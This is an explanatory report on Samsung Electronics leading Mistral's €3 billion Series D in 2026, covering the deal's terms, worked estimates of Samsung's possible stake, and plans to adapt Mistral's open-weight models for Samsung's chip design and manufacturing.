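# Samsung Electronics as lead investor in Mistral's €3 billion Series D

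## The two companies and the September 2026 funding round

Mistral, a French AI developer, announced on 8 September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of chips and consumer electronics, led the round. That afternoon the two companies signed an investment agreement at the Élysée Palace, the French president's official residence in Paris, and announced a partnership to build AI models for Samsung's chip design and manufacturing.

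The signing took place during a state visit, just after South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, had finished summit talks with his French counterpart, Emmanuel Macron. According to SayHiKorean's *Lee Jae Myung-Macron Summit* (2026), a reprint of a Korean government article, the two governments first exchanged nine accords on subjects from defence and nuclear energy to space and culture. Samsung and Mistral then signed theirs. Han (2026), in *Samsung Leads 4.7 Trillion Won Investment in French AI Firm Mistral*, identifies the people in the press photographs as Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive; Lee Jae-yong (also written Jay Y. Lee), Samsung's chairman; Lee Jong-myung, a Samsung executive vice president; and the two presidents.

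Samsung's investment agreement with Mistral was between two companies, and Choi (2026), in *South Korea and France Sign 16 Cooperation Documents During Summit*, reported it separately from the 16 government documents of the visit. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business association, counted three company agreements, according to Financial News' *FKI Holds Korea-France Business Roundtable* (2026). The other two were a memorandum of understanding between the cosmetics companies Cosmax and L'Oréal and a letter of intent between the nuclear companies KHNP and Orano. Such documents usually record a plan without committing anyone to spend money. South Korea's presidential office expected the Samsung deal to speed up high-tech cooperation between the two countries, according to Choi (2026) in *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit*.

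Korean reports of the ceremony call Samsung a "strategic investor", a term for a company that buys shares for business reasons, such as technology, customers or supply, as well as for a financial return. In its own statement, Samsung (2026) similarly refers to a "strategic equity stake" in support of long-term technical collaboration.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, after working as researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. The company develops large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. It also runs a chatbot, Le Chat, and rents out computing capacity.

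Mistral became known for its open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. When a developer publishes them, users can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies the press most often compares with Mistral, mainly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes an open-weight release of three small models and a large one, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. All four are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral also offers proprietary models, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised the company since its founding.

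Open weights make it easier to run a model on a customer's own servers (on-premises), so that the customer's data does not leave its network. Banks, manufacturers and armies care about this, and Mistral has built its sales pitch around it. The company calls it sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can keep using and controlling without needing a foreign supplier's permission. Its funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, describes four kinds of control: data stays inside the organisation, the customer can control and customise the models, the computing capacity is private and predictable, and the customer can audit the systems in daily use.

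The argument for a European AI supplier gained force in June 2026, when the United States limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft that politics had already affected access to such systems and that Europe needed its own supplier, though he did not name Anthropic (*French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*).

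By September 2026 Mistral was working in 20 countries and had more than 125 large companies as customers, including the aircraft maker Airbus, the bank HSBC and ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chipmaking machines. Bergqvist said Mistral was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, and Mensch told CNBC that he expected to beat that figure. Annual recurring revenue is what a company's current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over twelve months, so it can be well above the sales recorded in its accounts. The only figure available for the start of the year is an outside estimate. Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, put recurring revenue at $400 million in January 2026, so it would have to reach two and a half times that level within the year to meet the target.

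The €3 billion round and Mistral's valuation are large for a European AI company but small for the industry. Landauro and Howcroft compare the valuation, about $24 billion, with $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic.

### Samsung Electronics

Samsung Electronics is best known for its phones, televisions and household appliances. Its Device Solutions (DS) division, the part most relevant to this report, makes memory chips, which store data, and logic chips, which carry out calculations. The division also runs a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies have designed.

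Samsung makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and packaged beside an AI processor. It supplies the processor with data much faster than ordinary memory can. AI developers need large amounts of HBM to train and run big models, but they mostly buy it indirectly, inside processors and servers.

Within Samsung, Mistral's partner is the DS division. Its head, Young Hyun Jun, spoke for Samsung in the joint announcement, and its engineers are the intended users of the models. One aim is to improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and make it more consistent.

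Samsung had backed Mistral before the September 2026 round. Landauro and Howcroft describe that round as its first investment in the company, but The Asia Business Daily's *'European OpenAI' Raises 900 Billion Won* listed Samsung among the backers of a Mistral round in June 2024. The accounts differ because the earlier money came through Samsung's venture capital arm, according to Telecompaper's *Samsung eyes EUR 1 bln investment in French generative AI company Mistral*. In 2026, Samsung Electronics invested directly for the first time and led the round.

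### The terms of the Series D

Young companies usually raise money in stages by selling new shares. The stages after an initial "seed" round are lettered, so a Series D is the fourth lettered round. Orrick lists Mistral's earlier rounds: €105 million of seed money in June 2023, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. ASML led the September 2025 round. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) puts the resulting valuation at €11.7 billion.

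The €11.7 billion valuation of 2025 and the €21 billion valuation of 2026 are both post-money, meaning they include the cash just raised. *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) reports that the valuation nearly doubled, and it did rise by about 80%. But part of that increase is the €3 billion of new money. Without it, investors valued the existing business at about €18 billion, a little over 50% more than the 2025 valuation.

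New shares also cause dilution, a fall in the percentage of the company that an existing shareholder owns. Suppose a shareholder owned 10% of Mistral before the round and bought no shares in it. If all €3 billion went into new shares at a valuation of exactly €21 billion, that stake would fall to 10% × 18/21, or about 8.6%, of a company with more cash. Existing investors often buy shares in later rounds to limit dilution.

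A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms of a round, which the other investors then largely accept. It often invests the most money, but not always. Among the round's many investors, Mistral names Samsung as the lead and two others as co-leads: the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, and PSG Equity, an existing shareholder. Landauro and Howcroft instead describe the three as leading the round jointly.

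| Part in the round | Investors |
|---|---|
| Lead | Samsung Electronics |
| Co-leads | Scaleup Europe Fund; PSG Equity |
| Other new investors | Advent; funds and accounts under BlackRock's management; the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg |
| Returning technology companies | Nvidia, ASML, Salesforce Ventures |
| Returning banks | BNP Paribas CIB, Belfius, Bpifrance |
| Other returning investors | Lightspeed, Index Ventures, General Catalyst, a16z, DST Global, Korelya Capital, Eurazeo, Carmignac, Hillspire, Headline, Phoenix Court's Solar fund |

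Bergqvist said Microsoft did not take part in the round, though it was an existing investor and had agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure. The participants' individual shares of the €3 billion are not public. On the day of the announcement, Kwon (2026) cautioned in *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도* that the sum was the total for the whole round and that Samsung's contribution and percentage remained undisclosed.

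Mistral announced the round as the largest equity fundraising round ever completed by a European technology company, but other reports describe the record differently. Landauro and Howcroft limit it to privately owned firms, as does The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). This version is preferable because it makes clear that the record excludes companies already on a stock exchange, as well as borrowing. Techzine's *Mistral raises 3 billion, Samsung leads round* (2026) drops the word "equity", which widens the claim to investment rounds of any kind. Han makes a larger error by attributing the record to Samsung's investment rather than to the round as a whole.

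Mistral lists frontier research, meaning work on the most capable models, as the first use of the money, followed by computing capacity for training them, infrastructure, sales and expansion abroad. It gave no breakdown, and research overlaps with data centres because machines account for much of the cost of training a large model. Mensch talked mostly about computing. He told the Financial Times that the round would give Mistral about as much capacity as the Chinese AI labs have. He chose that comparison because those labs have kept up with American rivals on far smaller budgets. Over the long term, he said, Mistral wants to rely entirely on capacity it builds itself. Mealha reports that Mistral was already spending €4 billion on data centres, with one site running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden.

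### From April to September

The publicly known part of the story begins with Macron's arrival in Seoul on 2 April 2026, for the first state visit to South Korea by a French president since 2015. He planned to meet the heads of Samsung, Naver and Hyundai Motor, according to The Star's *South Korea, France to upgrade ties to strategic partnership, Blue House says* (2026). Mensch came to South Korea at the same time.

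On the day Macron landed, Mensch and other Mistral executives met Jun, the head of the DS division, at Samsung's chip campus in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. The accounts of the meeting rely on unnamed industry sources. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* said that Mistral wanted a stable supply of semiconductors for its models and growing infrastructure at a time when memory was scarce. The Investor also reported talks on securing advanced memory chips. Neither account mentioned Samsung buying shares.

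The next day, 3 April, President Lee gave a state luncheon for Macron, and photographers captured Mensch talking with Lee Jae-yong. Mensch also met South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee that day. DigitalToday's *National AI Strategy Committee discusses South Korea-France AI cooperation with Mistral* notes that he had requested the meeting. During the same visit, the two governments signed a letter of intent on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, which led to the memorandum they signed in September.

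In April, Samsung also said that it would consider investments and acquisitions where needed to speed up the development and sale of robots. Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* mentioned this remark in July. The remark shows that Samsung was willing to buy into other companies that spring, but it is not evidence that Samsung was interested in language models.

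News of the fundraising came in June. Mistral had opened early talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation close to €20 billion, according to the reports that Particle's *Mistral AI Seeks €3 Billion at Near €20 Billion Valuation* summarised. Most of the money was to go into European data centres, with a goal of about one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. (Data-centre operators measure large sites by the electrical power they draw; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

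Samsung was first linked to the round on 22 July, the day after Microsoft's infrastructure deal. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Samsung was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of euros and might put in about €1 billion, and that EQT's Scaleup Europe Fund was also negotiating. Mistral declined to comment, Samsung did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Reuters could not confirm the story at the time. Both investors eventually joined the round, and the final valuation was slightly above the reported €20 billion.

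The date of the ceremony was partly due to a film summit. In April Macron had proposed that the two countries jointly host a summit on film and the moving image in France that September, according to a statement from South Korea's presidential office. President Lee travelled to the Riviera for it on 7 September, then went to Paris for the state visit. Mistral announced its funding on the morning of 8 September, before Kwon's article appeared at 8.27 a.m. Paris time. Kwon still described cooperation in memory supply, data centres and Samsung's own products as possible results of the investment. By late afternoon the companies had signed at the Élysée, and the partnership they announced was for AI in Samsung's chip operations.

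## How much Samsung invested and what share it could hold

Samsung has confirmed that it led Mistral's round and bought shares, but it did not disclose the amount when it signed the deal. MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) noted the omission the next morning. The size of the round and the valuation still limit how large the stake could be. If Samsung invested €1 billion, the highest figure in the July press reports, the shares it bought would amount to at most 4.8% of Mistral.

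### What a lead investor does

A private company has no stock market price, so it needs a lead investor to negotiate a price for its shares. The lead first examines the company's accounts, contracts and technology (due diligence). A short term sheet then sets out the valuation and the main rights that come with the new shares, and lawyers turn it into contracts. Other big investors may still do their own checks and ask for extra rights in side agreements.

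Leading a round does not automatically give an investor control of the company, a board seat or most of the new shares. The lead investor also does not normally promise to cover the shortfall if other investors drop out, whereas a bank underwriting a share sale on a stock exchange sometimes does.

The title of lead investor also has some publicity value. In its announcement, which StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* appears to reprint, Mistral cites both ASML's lead of the previous round and Samsung's lead of this one as a sign that advanced manufacturers trust its approach. Mistral therefore had a reason to name Samsung first, whoever did most of the negotiating.

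Most accounts follow Mistral in calling Samsung the lead and the other two investors co-leads, while the Reuters reporters Landauro and Howcroft say all three led jointly. The accounts that match Mistral's are poor independent evidence. Latham & Watkins, which acted for two of the investors, describes the roles in *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026) with exactly the same sentence as Orrick, Mistral's law firm. Both firms probably took it from an agreed text.

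Both versions can be true if Samsung was the first among three leads. The roles seem to have been settled late. In July Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reported that EQT was in talks to "lead or co-lead" through the Scaleup Europe Fund.

Samsung shared the lead with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG, so it is less safe to assume that it invested the most than if it had led alone. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* puts the Scaleup Europe Fund at roughly €5 billion. If Samsung invested €1 billion, the fund would have had to commit about a fifth of its money to one company to match it. Samsung is therefore more likely than the fund to have made the larger investment, though this is a guess based on their resources. PSG, which had backed Mistral since the 2025 round, did not publish its amount either.

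Samsung's title of lead investor gives little indication of how much it invested, even if it invested the most. Mistral named 23 investors. If they had split the €3 billion equally, each would have put in about €130 million, so Samsung could in principle have been the largest investor with only slightly more than that. No real round with lead investors is split so evenly.

### The sums in the headlines

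Three sums appear in coverage of the deal, and they are easy to mix up:

- €3 billion, or about 4.7 trillion won, is what all the investors put in together.
- Samsung's own contribution is some part of that, undisclosed at signing.
- About €1 billion is what the Financial Times reported in July that Samsung might invest, while the talks were still going on.

Korean headlines make it easy to mistake the round's total for Samsung's own investment because they put Samsung's name next to the total. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*, and Kwon both describe Samsung as leading a 4.7 trillion won investment. Both headlines are accurate, and both articles distinguish Samsung's contribution from the total.

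The July figure also needs care, because €1 billion was only the top of the reported range. TechNews' *繼微軟後三星也來了！擬砸 10 億歐元投資 Mistral，估值衝破 200 億歐元* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the Financial Times story, gives it as the most Samsung might invest, as does Kwon. Yet headlines soon presented the sum as the planned amount. Edaily's *삼성전자, 유럽 최대 AI 스타트업 미스트랄에 1.7조 투자 검토* (2026) reported that Samsung was considering an investment of 1.7 trillion won.

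The figure of 1.7 trillion won no longer matches €1 billion. On the day of the announcement, Financial News (2026) converted Mistral's €21 billion valuation into 32.8 trillion won, which makes €1 billion about 1.56 trillion won. The difference comes from exchange rates and rounding, and does not mean that Samsung cut its investment over the summer.

The €1 billion figure rests on the Financial Times report alone. Sifted's own source, who had direct knowledge, confirmed that Samsung was in talks, but Sifted did not report that this person confirmed the amount, and it warned that the terms could still change. The Financial Times was right about EQT's fund and nearly right about the valuation, but the size of an investment can easily change in the last weeks of a negotiation. It seems best to read the July report as a range, from a few hundred million euros to about €1 billion.

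Official filings could settle the question. South Korean listed companies report their holdings in other companies, and Samsung's *2026 3Q Interim Business Report* (2026), filed in November, is its first periodic report to cover the month of the deal. The stock exchange notice of that report contains only a link, with no figures. If the report or a later one lists Mistral, the figure given there would replace any estimate from the September announcements. Mistral may not appear immediately, because investors often pay some weeks after signing and companies can group smaller holdings together in their accounts. French companies must also file capital increases with France's company register, and the documents sometimes name the investors for whom the company reserved the new shares.

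### From money to a percentage

The sum itself is short:

share of the company = money invested ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose, for illustration, that Mistral had 18 million shares before the round. Investors valued the existing business at €18 billion, so each share cost €1,000. The €3 billion then bought 3 million new shares, which brought the total to 21 million. An investor who put in €1 billion received 1 million shares, or 4.76% of the total (1 ÷ 21). Mistral's actual share count doesn't change this percentage, because it cancels out.

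Samsung's share should be calculated from Mistral's value after the round, including the new money. Dividing by the value before the round, a common mistake, gives 1 ÷ 18, or 5.6%, which is too high because it leaves out the shares that investors bought in the round, including Samsung's own.

The method gives a figure consistent with ASML's reported stake in Mistral. ASML announced in 2025 that it had invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. Caisse des Dépôts gives the valuation after that round as €11.7 billion, and 1.3 ÷ 11.7 is 11.1%.

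The table below shows the same calculation for Samsung. The last column compares each amount with Samsung's operating profit from July to September 2026.

| If Samsung invested | Part of the €3 billion round | Largest possible stake from this round | In won | Part of Samsung's quarterly operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion | 17% | 2.4% | 0.78 trillion | 0.7% |
| €1 billion | 33% | 4.8% | 1.56 trillion | 1.5% |
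| €2 billion | 67% | 9.5% | 3.1 trillion | 2.9% |
| €3 billion (the whole round) | 100% | 14.3% | 4.7 trillion | 4.4% |

Samsung can't have invested the amount in the bottom row, because other investors took part. Nothing in the July reports suggests that it invested €2 billion, either. If Reuters means at least €200 million by "hundreds of millions", the reported range would give Samsung a stake of roughly 1% to 4.8%.

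These percentages are upper limits because Mistral gave its valuation as "more than" €21 billion, and the same investment buys a smaller share at a higher valuation. At €22 billion, €1 billion would buy 4.5%. Latham & Watkins give a flat €21 billion, and Landauro and Howcroft "around" €21 billion, so the true figure is probably close to that. Even at €20.8 billion, the stake would still round to 4.8%, so uncertainty about the valuation matters far less than uncertainty about how much Samsung invested.

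An option pool could change the percentage more. Young companies usually set aside this block of shares for employees to buy later at a fixed price, and investors usually count those shares in the valuation as if they already existed. Two accurate reports could give different percentages for the same stake, depending on whether they count the options. If 2 million of the 21 million shares in the example were unused options, Samsung's 1 million shares would be 4.8% of the full count, but 1 ÷ 19, or 5.3%, of the shares people hold today. If the valuation left the options out, and they came on top of the 21 million, Samsung's share of the full count would fall to 1 ÷ 23, or 4.3%.

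Samsung's share of the votes could also differ from its share of the company, because a company can give some shares, typically the founders', more votes than others. If the founders in the example held 5 million shares with two votes each, Samsung would have 3.8% of the 26 million votes. Investors in late rounds also often receive preference shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company at a low price. Preference shares would not change Samsung's percentage, but each would be worth more than an employee's ordinary share. Mistral's announcement does not describe the classes of shares it issued.

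An investor can also buy existing shares from employees or early backers alongside new ones. The company receives no money from such a purchase, so it may not be counted in the size of a round. The ceilings in the table apply only to what Samsung bought within the €3 billion.

### A little over a day's profit

A billion euros would be a third of the largest round Mistral has raised, and more than the $1 billion (about €860 million) in annual recurring revenue it hoped to reach by the end of 2026.

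The investment is small for Samsung, which made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won ($80.5 billion) between July and September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Samsung reports record quarterly profits on AI boom*. That averages about 1.17 trillion won a day, so Samsung earned €1 billion about every 32 hours and the equivalent of the entire €3 billion round in about four days.

Operating profit leaves out taxes and financial gains and losses, so it flatters the comparison a little. 김 (2026), in *삼성전자 분기 영업익 107조 시대…'75조' 주주환원 향방 1월 결정*, gives Samsung's net profit for the quarter as 75.1 trillion won, and €1 billion is about 2% of that. The quarter was also exceptional. Operating profit had grown almost ninefold in a year on demand for AI chips, and a year earlier the same cheque would have come to about 13% of the quarterly figure. (Buying shares is not an expense, either: Samsung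 swapped cash for an asset that it may be able to sell.)

Samsung spent too small a part of its cash for the investment to show strong confidence in Mistral. The amount is equally consistent with several motives. Samsung could have invested because it expects Mistral to become one of the world's leading AI developers, because a stake was a cheap way to secure the attention of a useful supplier, or partly because the two presidents were about to meet.

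The investment's small size relative to Samsung's profit counts against the idea that Samsung invested mainly to raise its own profits through a rise in Mistral's value. Suppose Samsung put in €1 billion and Mistral's valuation then doubled without any new shares. Samsung would gain €1 billion, equal to about 32 hours of profit at the autumn's rate. Its managers may well want a good return, but one of that size would hardly affect Samsung's results.

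Samsung's other commitments to the deal are better evidence of serious interest than the money it invested. Its chairman attended the signing in Paris, and the head of its chip division took part in the talks from April. Samsung also agreed to use Mistral's models on some of its most closely guarded data.

### Samsung's earlier investment

The September investment was the first by Samsung Electronics itself, but Samsung's venture arm may hold shares from an earlier round. MergerLinks' *General Catalyst led a €600m Series B round in Mistral AI* (2024) lists "Samsung Venture" among the investors in the June 2024 round.

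Mistral's 2026 investor list distinguishes Samsung Electronics from its venture arm. The list, as reproduced in Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026), describes PSG as an "existing investor" but does not apply that label to Samsung Electronics. It also does not include the venture arm among the 17 other existing investors that invested again.

The venture arm's 2024 investment was probably modest, though the amount is unclear. MergerLinks names 21 investors in that €600 million round, an average of less than €30 million each, and General Catalyst, as lead, may well have invested more than that.

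Whatever stake the venture arm got has since shrunk, assuming it kept its shares and bought no more. Caisse des Dépôts does not name it among the participants in the 2025 round. That round raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, so earlier shareholders kept 10 ÷ 11.7, or 85%, of their previous percentage. The 2026 round left them with at least 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, of that. Together the two rounds cut an old stake to roughly 73% of its former size, so a 0.5% holding in June 2024 would now be a little under 0.4%.

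The venture arm may also have sold its shares. If it still has them, Samsung as a group owns slightly more of Mistral than the table shows. If Samsung invested €1 billion, an extra few tenths of a percentage point would bring the group's total above 5%.

### Board seats, vetoes and information

In a private company, an investor's percentage matters less than the rights it negotiates alongside its stake. A shareholder with 4% of the votes will lose any vote in which the others disagree with it, but a contract can give it a board seat or a non-voting observer on the board. The contract can also include a veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing shares with better terms, and information rights, which oblige the company to send the investor its accounts, budgets and forecasts. Lead investors often ask for some of these rights.

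The September announcements and press reports mention no board seat, veto or information rights for Samsung, and nothing is publicly known about any such rights. Samsung links its stake to "long-term technology collaboration", a purpose that doesn't indicate its powers as a shareholder.

This silence is weak evidence that Samsung has no special rights. Investors usually put such rights in a shareholders' agreement, which the parties keep private, and basic information rights are so routine that few companies would announce them. A board seat would be harder to keep private, because directors' names usually become public eventually. ASML announced a seat on a Mistral committee along with its investment in 2025. Samsung disclosed neither an amount nor a role, so it may have asked for less than ASML did, or it may prefer to disclose less.

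Samsung's accounts could eventually show signs of whether it obtained more than shares in Mistral. Under international accounting rules, which South Korea has adopted, a company that holds less than 20% of another normally records the shares as a financial asset. If it has significant influence over the other company, it treats that company as an "associate" instead, and a board seat is one of the usual signs of influence. With a stake of around 5% or less, Samsung would have little reason to class Mistral as an associate unless it had obtained something beyond its shares.

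## Running Mistral's models inside Samsung's chip plants

Samsung says it made the deal because it wants AI models trained on its own chip data and running on its own machines. Its DS division will build them with Mistral's tools, including the Mistral Large language model. Han reports that Samsung will introduce the models in phases for chip design, data analysis on the factory floor, defect prediction and process optimisation. The two companies will also build the surrounding software together.

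Samsung plans to extend the work across its memory, foundry and logic businesses and eventually to connect customers and partners, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026). Connecting customers will be delicate because foundry customers hand over unreleased designs in confidence, and some of them compete with one another or with Samsung. Samsung would need their permission to train a shared model on those designs.

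### Terms the companies left out

The companies published no price for the work and no dates for its phases. They also published no target for yield or development time, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether the project has succeeded.

They also did not say whether the arrangement is exclusive. If it isn't, Mistral could use what its engineers learn about chipmaking in work for SK hynix or Micron, Samsung's main rivals in memory, and Samsung could run other developers' models alongside Mistral's.

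Ownership of the finished models is unclear too. Korean reports call them Samsung's "own", which suggests that Samsung will keep the adapted weights. The contract would still have to settle who may reuse the training methods, tests and software that the two companies develop together.

The lawyers probably also had to discuss Mistral's standard terms for customers who run its products on their own servers. Mistral (2026) reserves the right to one audit a year, at ten business days' notice, and the customer must give the auditor access to its premises and computer systems. Mistral also owns the anonymised data on how customers use its products, including performance metrics. Samsung would be very unlikely to accept either term for the systems that hold its process recipes. A customer of its size can usually negotiate its own contract, and Samsung's is private.

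### Why Samsung wants the models on its own servers

In March 2023, Samsung's DS division began to let staff use ChatGPT. The magazine Economist Korea reported that within about three weeks, employees had entered internal material three times. One pasted in faulty source code from an equipment measurement program, another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment, and a third entered a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts. In May, Bloomberg reported that the company had banned generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks, partly because data on outside servers is hard to retrieve or delete.

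The employees were trying to do ordinary work faster. Two of the three cases involved code for factory equipment, which is similar to the work Samsung now wants Mistral's models to do. A ban stopped the leaks but left engineers without a useful tool.

South Korean law adds to the pressure. The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the government designate "national core technology", meaning technology whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The list includes design and process technology for advanced memory and foundry chips. A company that developed such technology with state research money needs government approval to sell or transfer it abroad. Other holders must report the export beforehand. Anyone who illegally takes national core technology out of the country faces at least three years in prison.

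Much of what the DS division handles falls into this category, according to 박, so its engineers can't simply put design data, process conditions or yield figures into an outside AI service. Keeping the data in the plant makes it easier to comply with the law, though the law does not require on-premises AI.

Even if the models run on Samsung's premises, showing protected process data to engineers from Mistral, a French company, could itself legally count as a transfer of technology. Samsung could reduce that risk by having its own staff handle the data while Mistral supplies the tools and advice.

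Mistral's experience with such installations is the main reason Samsung chose it, according to Korean reporters 권 (2026), in *[종합] 삼성, 佛 미스트랄 AI에 지분 투자…‘AI 동맹’ 넓혀 반도체 제조 혁신* and 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅…'프랑스 AI' 미스트랄, 반도체 핵심 파트너로 급부상*. That experience is a good reason to prefer Mistral to an ordinary cloud chatbot, but other companies also supply on-premises models. Google, for example, sells a version of its closed Gemini models for customers' own data centres. Open weights add the freedom to retrain the model itself.

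### How to adapt a general model to a factory

Neither company has described its procedure. Engineers who adapt an open-weight model to a business usually start by copying it onto the company's servers and training it further on internal documents, such as process manuals, failure reports, design rules and code. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable.

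The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a manual names the gas for an etching step and the model gave that name a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.69. Over billions of tokens, the model learns the plant's vocabulary and many of its working habits.

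Fine-tuning then teaches the model particular tasks from labelled examples, such as a machine's alarm log paired with the cause that engineers later confirmed. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. One common method is low-rank adaptation. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, it learns a correction from two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. These hold about 131,000 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. Samsung could keep one add-on for circuit design and another for etching, and switch between them on the same base model.

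Training is a poor way to store facts that change every week, such as a machine's current settings. For these, engineers use retrieval, in which a search program finds the relevant passages in an internal database and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. Retrieval also helps protect confidential information. A model trained on a confidential recipe might reveal it to any employee who asks, but a search program can check whether that employee may see the document before retrieving it.

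The last job is to connect the model to inspection and equipment data. Suppose chips near the edge of some wafers start to fail. An image model sorts the test results and labels the pattern as a ring. The language model writes a database query to trace the affected batches, and the results show that 14 of the 15 went through the same etching chamber. If four chambers share the work equally, only about four of the 15 would go through that chamber by chance. The language model then retrieves a maintenance note about a new part in that chamber and drafts a report. An engineer decides whether to stop the machine.

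In this example, an image model detected the fault, and the language model shortened the search for the cause. Samsung uses the word "AI" for both jobs in its announcement, although they need different models.

| Job in the plant | Model that does most of the work | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in inspection images | Image model | Similar past cases, a draft report |
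| Noticing that a machine's pressure or temperature is drifting | Sensor model, trained on measurements over time | A likely explanation from manuals and maintenance notes |
| Choosing better settings for a process step | Physics simulation or statistical model | Analysis code, suggestions for experiments |
| Designing and checking circuits | Language model working with design software | Circuit code, tests and corrections |

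Some language models can now read images, which blurs the division a little. But a plant takes enormous numbers of inspection images, and a small specialised model can sort them far more cheaply than a giant general one. Image models also have a longer record in this work. *Wafer Map Failure Pattern Recognition and Similarity Ranking for Large-Scale Data Sets* (Wu, Jang and Chen, 2015) presented a well-known collection of 811,457 wafer maps from real production. Only about a fifth of the maps had labels, which suggests that expert labelling is scarce even when data is plentiful.

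Samsung seems to be hiring with this in mind. 박 reports that its DS division recently recruited Han Bo-hyung, a specialist in deep learning and computer vision, and Han Tae-rin, a data engineer.

### What a few points of yield are worth

If a wafer holds 600 chips and 60% of them work, it produces 360 good chips. If better analysis raises the yield to 63%, the same wafer produces 378. Those 18 extra chips are a 5% increase in output for almost the same manufacturing cost, so the cost of each good chip falls by nearly 5%.

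The gain is larger when the starting yield is low. At a yield of 90%, three more percentage points would increase output by only 3.3%. New manufacturing processes usually start with low yields, so AI that helps engineers find problems could be worth more in the first months than on an old production line. In the example, a plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month and reaches 63% one month sooner gains 180,000 working chips.

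Samsung will find it harder to prove that AI caused such a gain. Yields normally rise as engineers gain experience with a process, so a comparison of yields before and after the introduction of Mistral's models would include improvements that would have happened anyway. Samsung could run a fairer test by introducing the models on some production lines first and comparing those with similar lines making the same product. The phased introduction makes this possible, though Samsung may never publish the results.

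### Evidence from chip design and manufacturing

The published evidence is much better for chip design than for manufacturing. Design work is mostly text and code, and researchers can test a model's answers without access to a plant.

The best-known early attempt was Nvidia's. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene, Kirby and colleagues, 2023) took Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models and trained them further on more than 20 billion tokens of Nvidia's internal design documents and code, then fine-tuned them and added retrieval, much as Samsung might do with Mistral Large. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software, and roughly matched it at summarising and analysing bugs. Nvidia ran these tests itself, on tasks that favoured a model trained on its own material, but a chipmaker wants that advantage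 from private training.

Long training on chip documents may also make a model worse at following instructions. Deng, Bai and Ren addressed this in *ChipAlign* (2025) by blending the weights of a chip model with those of a general model that was good at following instructions. Scores on an instruction-following test rose by up to 26.6%, and scores on questions from real chip production by 8.25%. A customer can blend models this way only if it has their weights.

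*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harder design tasks. Experienced hardware engineers wrote its 783 problems, which fall into 13 categories and use Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The best models of mid-2025 solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems at the first attempt. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is better evidence of how hard the work is than of what AI can do in late 2026.

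*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that used language models to propose and test changes to code. The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google's engineers put this small improvement through the same checks as any human engineer's work, then included it in the design of an upcoming AI processor.

For manufacturing, *SemiKong* (Nguyen et al., 2024) describes a model trained on semiconductor texts, with a focus on etching. The model gave better answers than larger general models on the paper's tests, but these measured knowledge of chipmaking rather than yield in a working plant. Yield data is among a chipmaker's most closely guarded information, so the studies most relevant to Samsung's plans are the least likely to be published. Overall, the evidence makes faster chip design quite likely. A gain in yield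 is plausible, but it depends more on the image and sensor models and on how well Samsung connects them.

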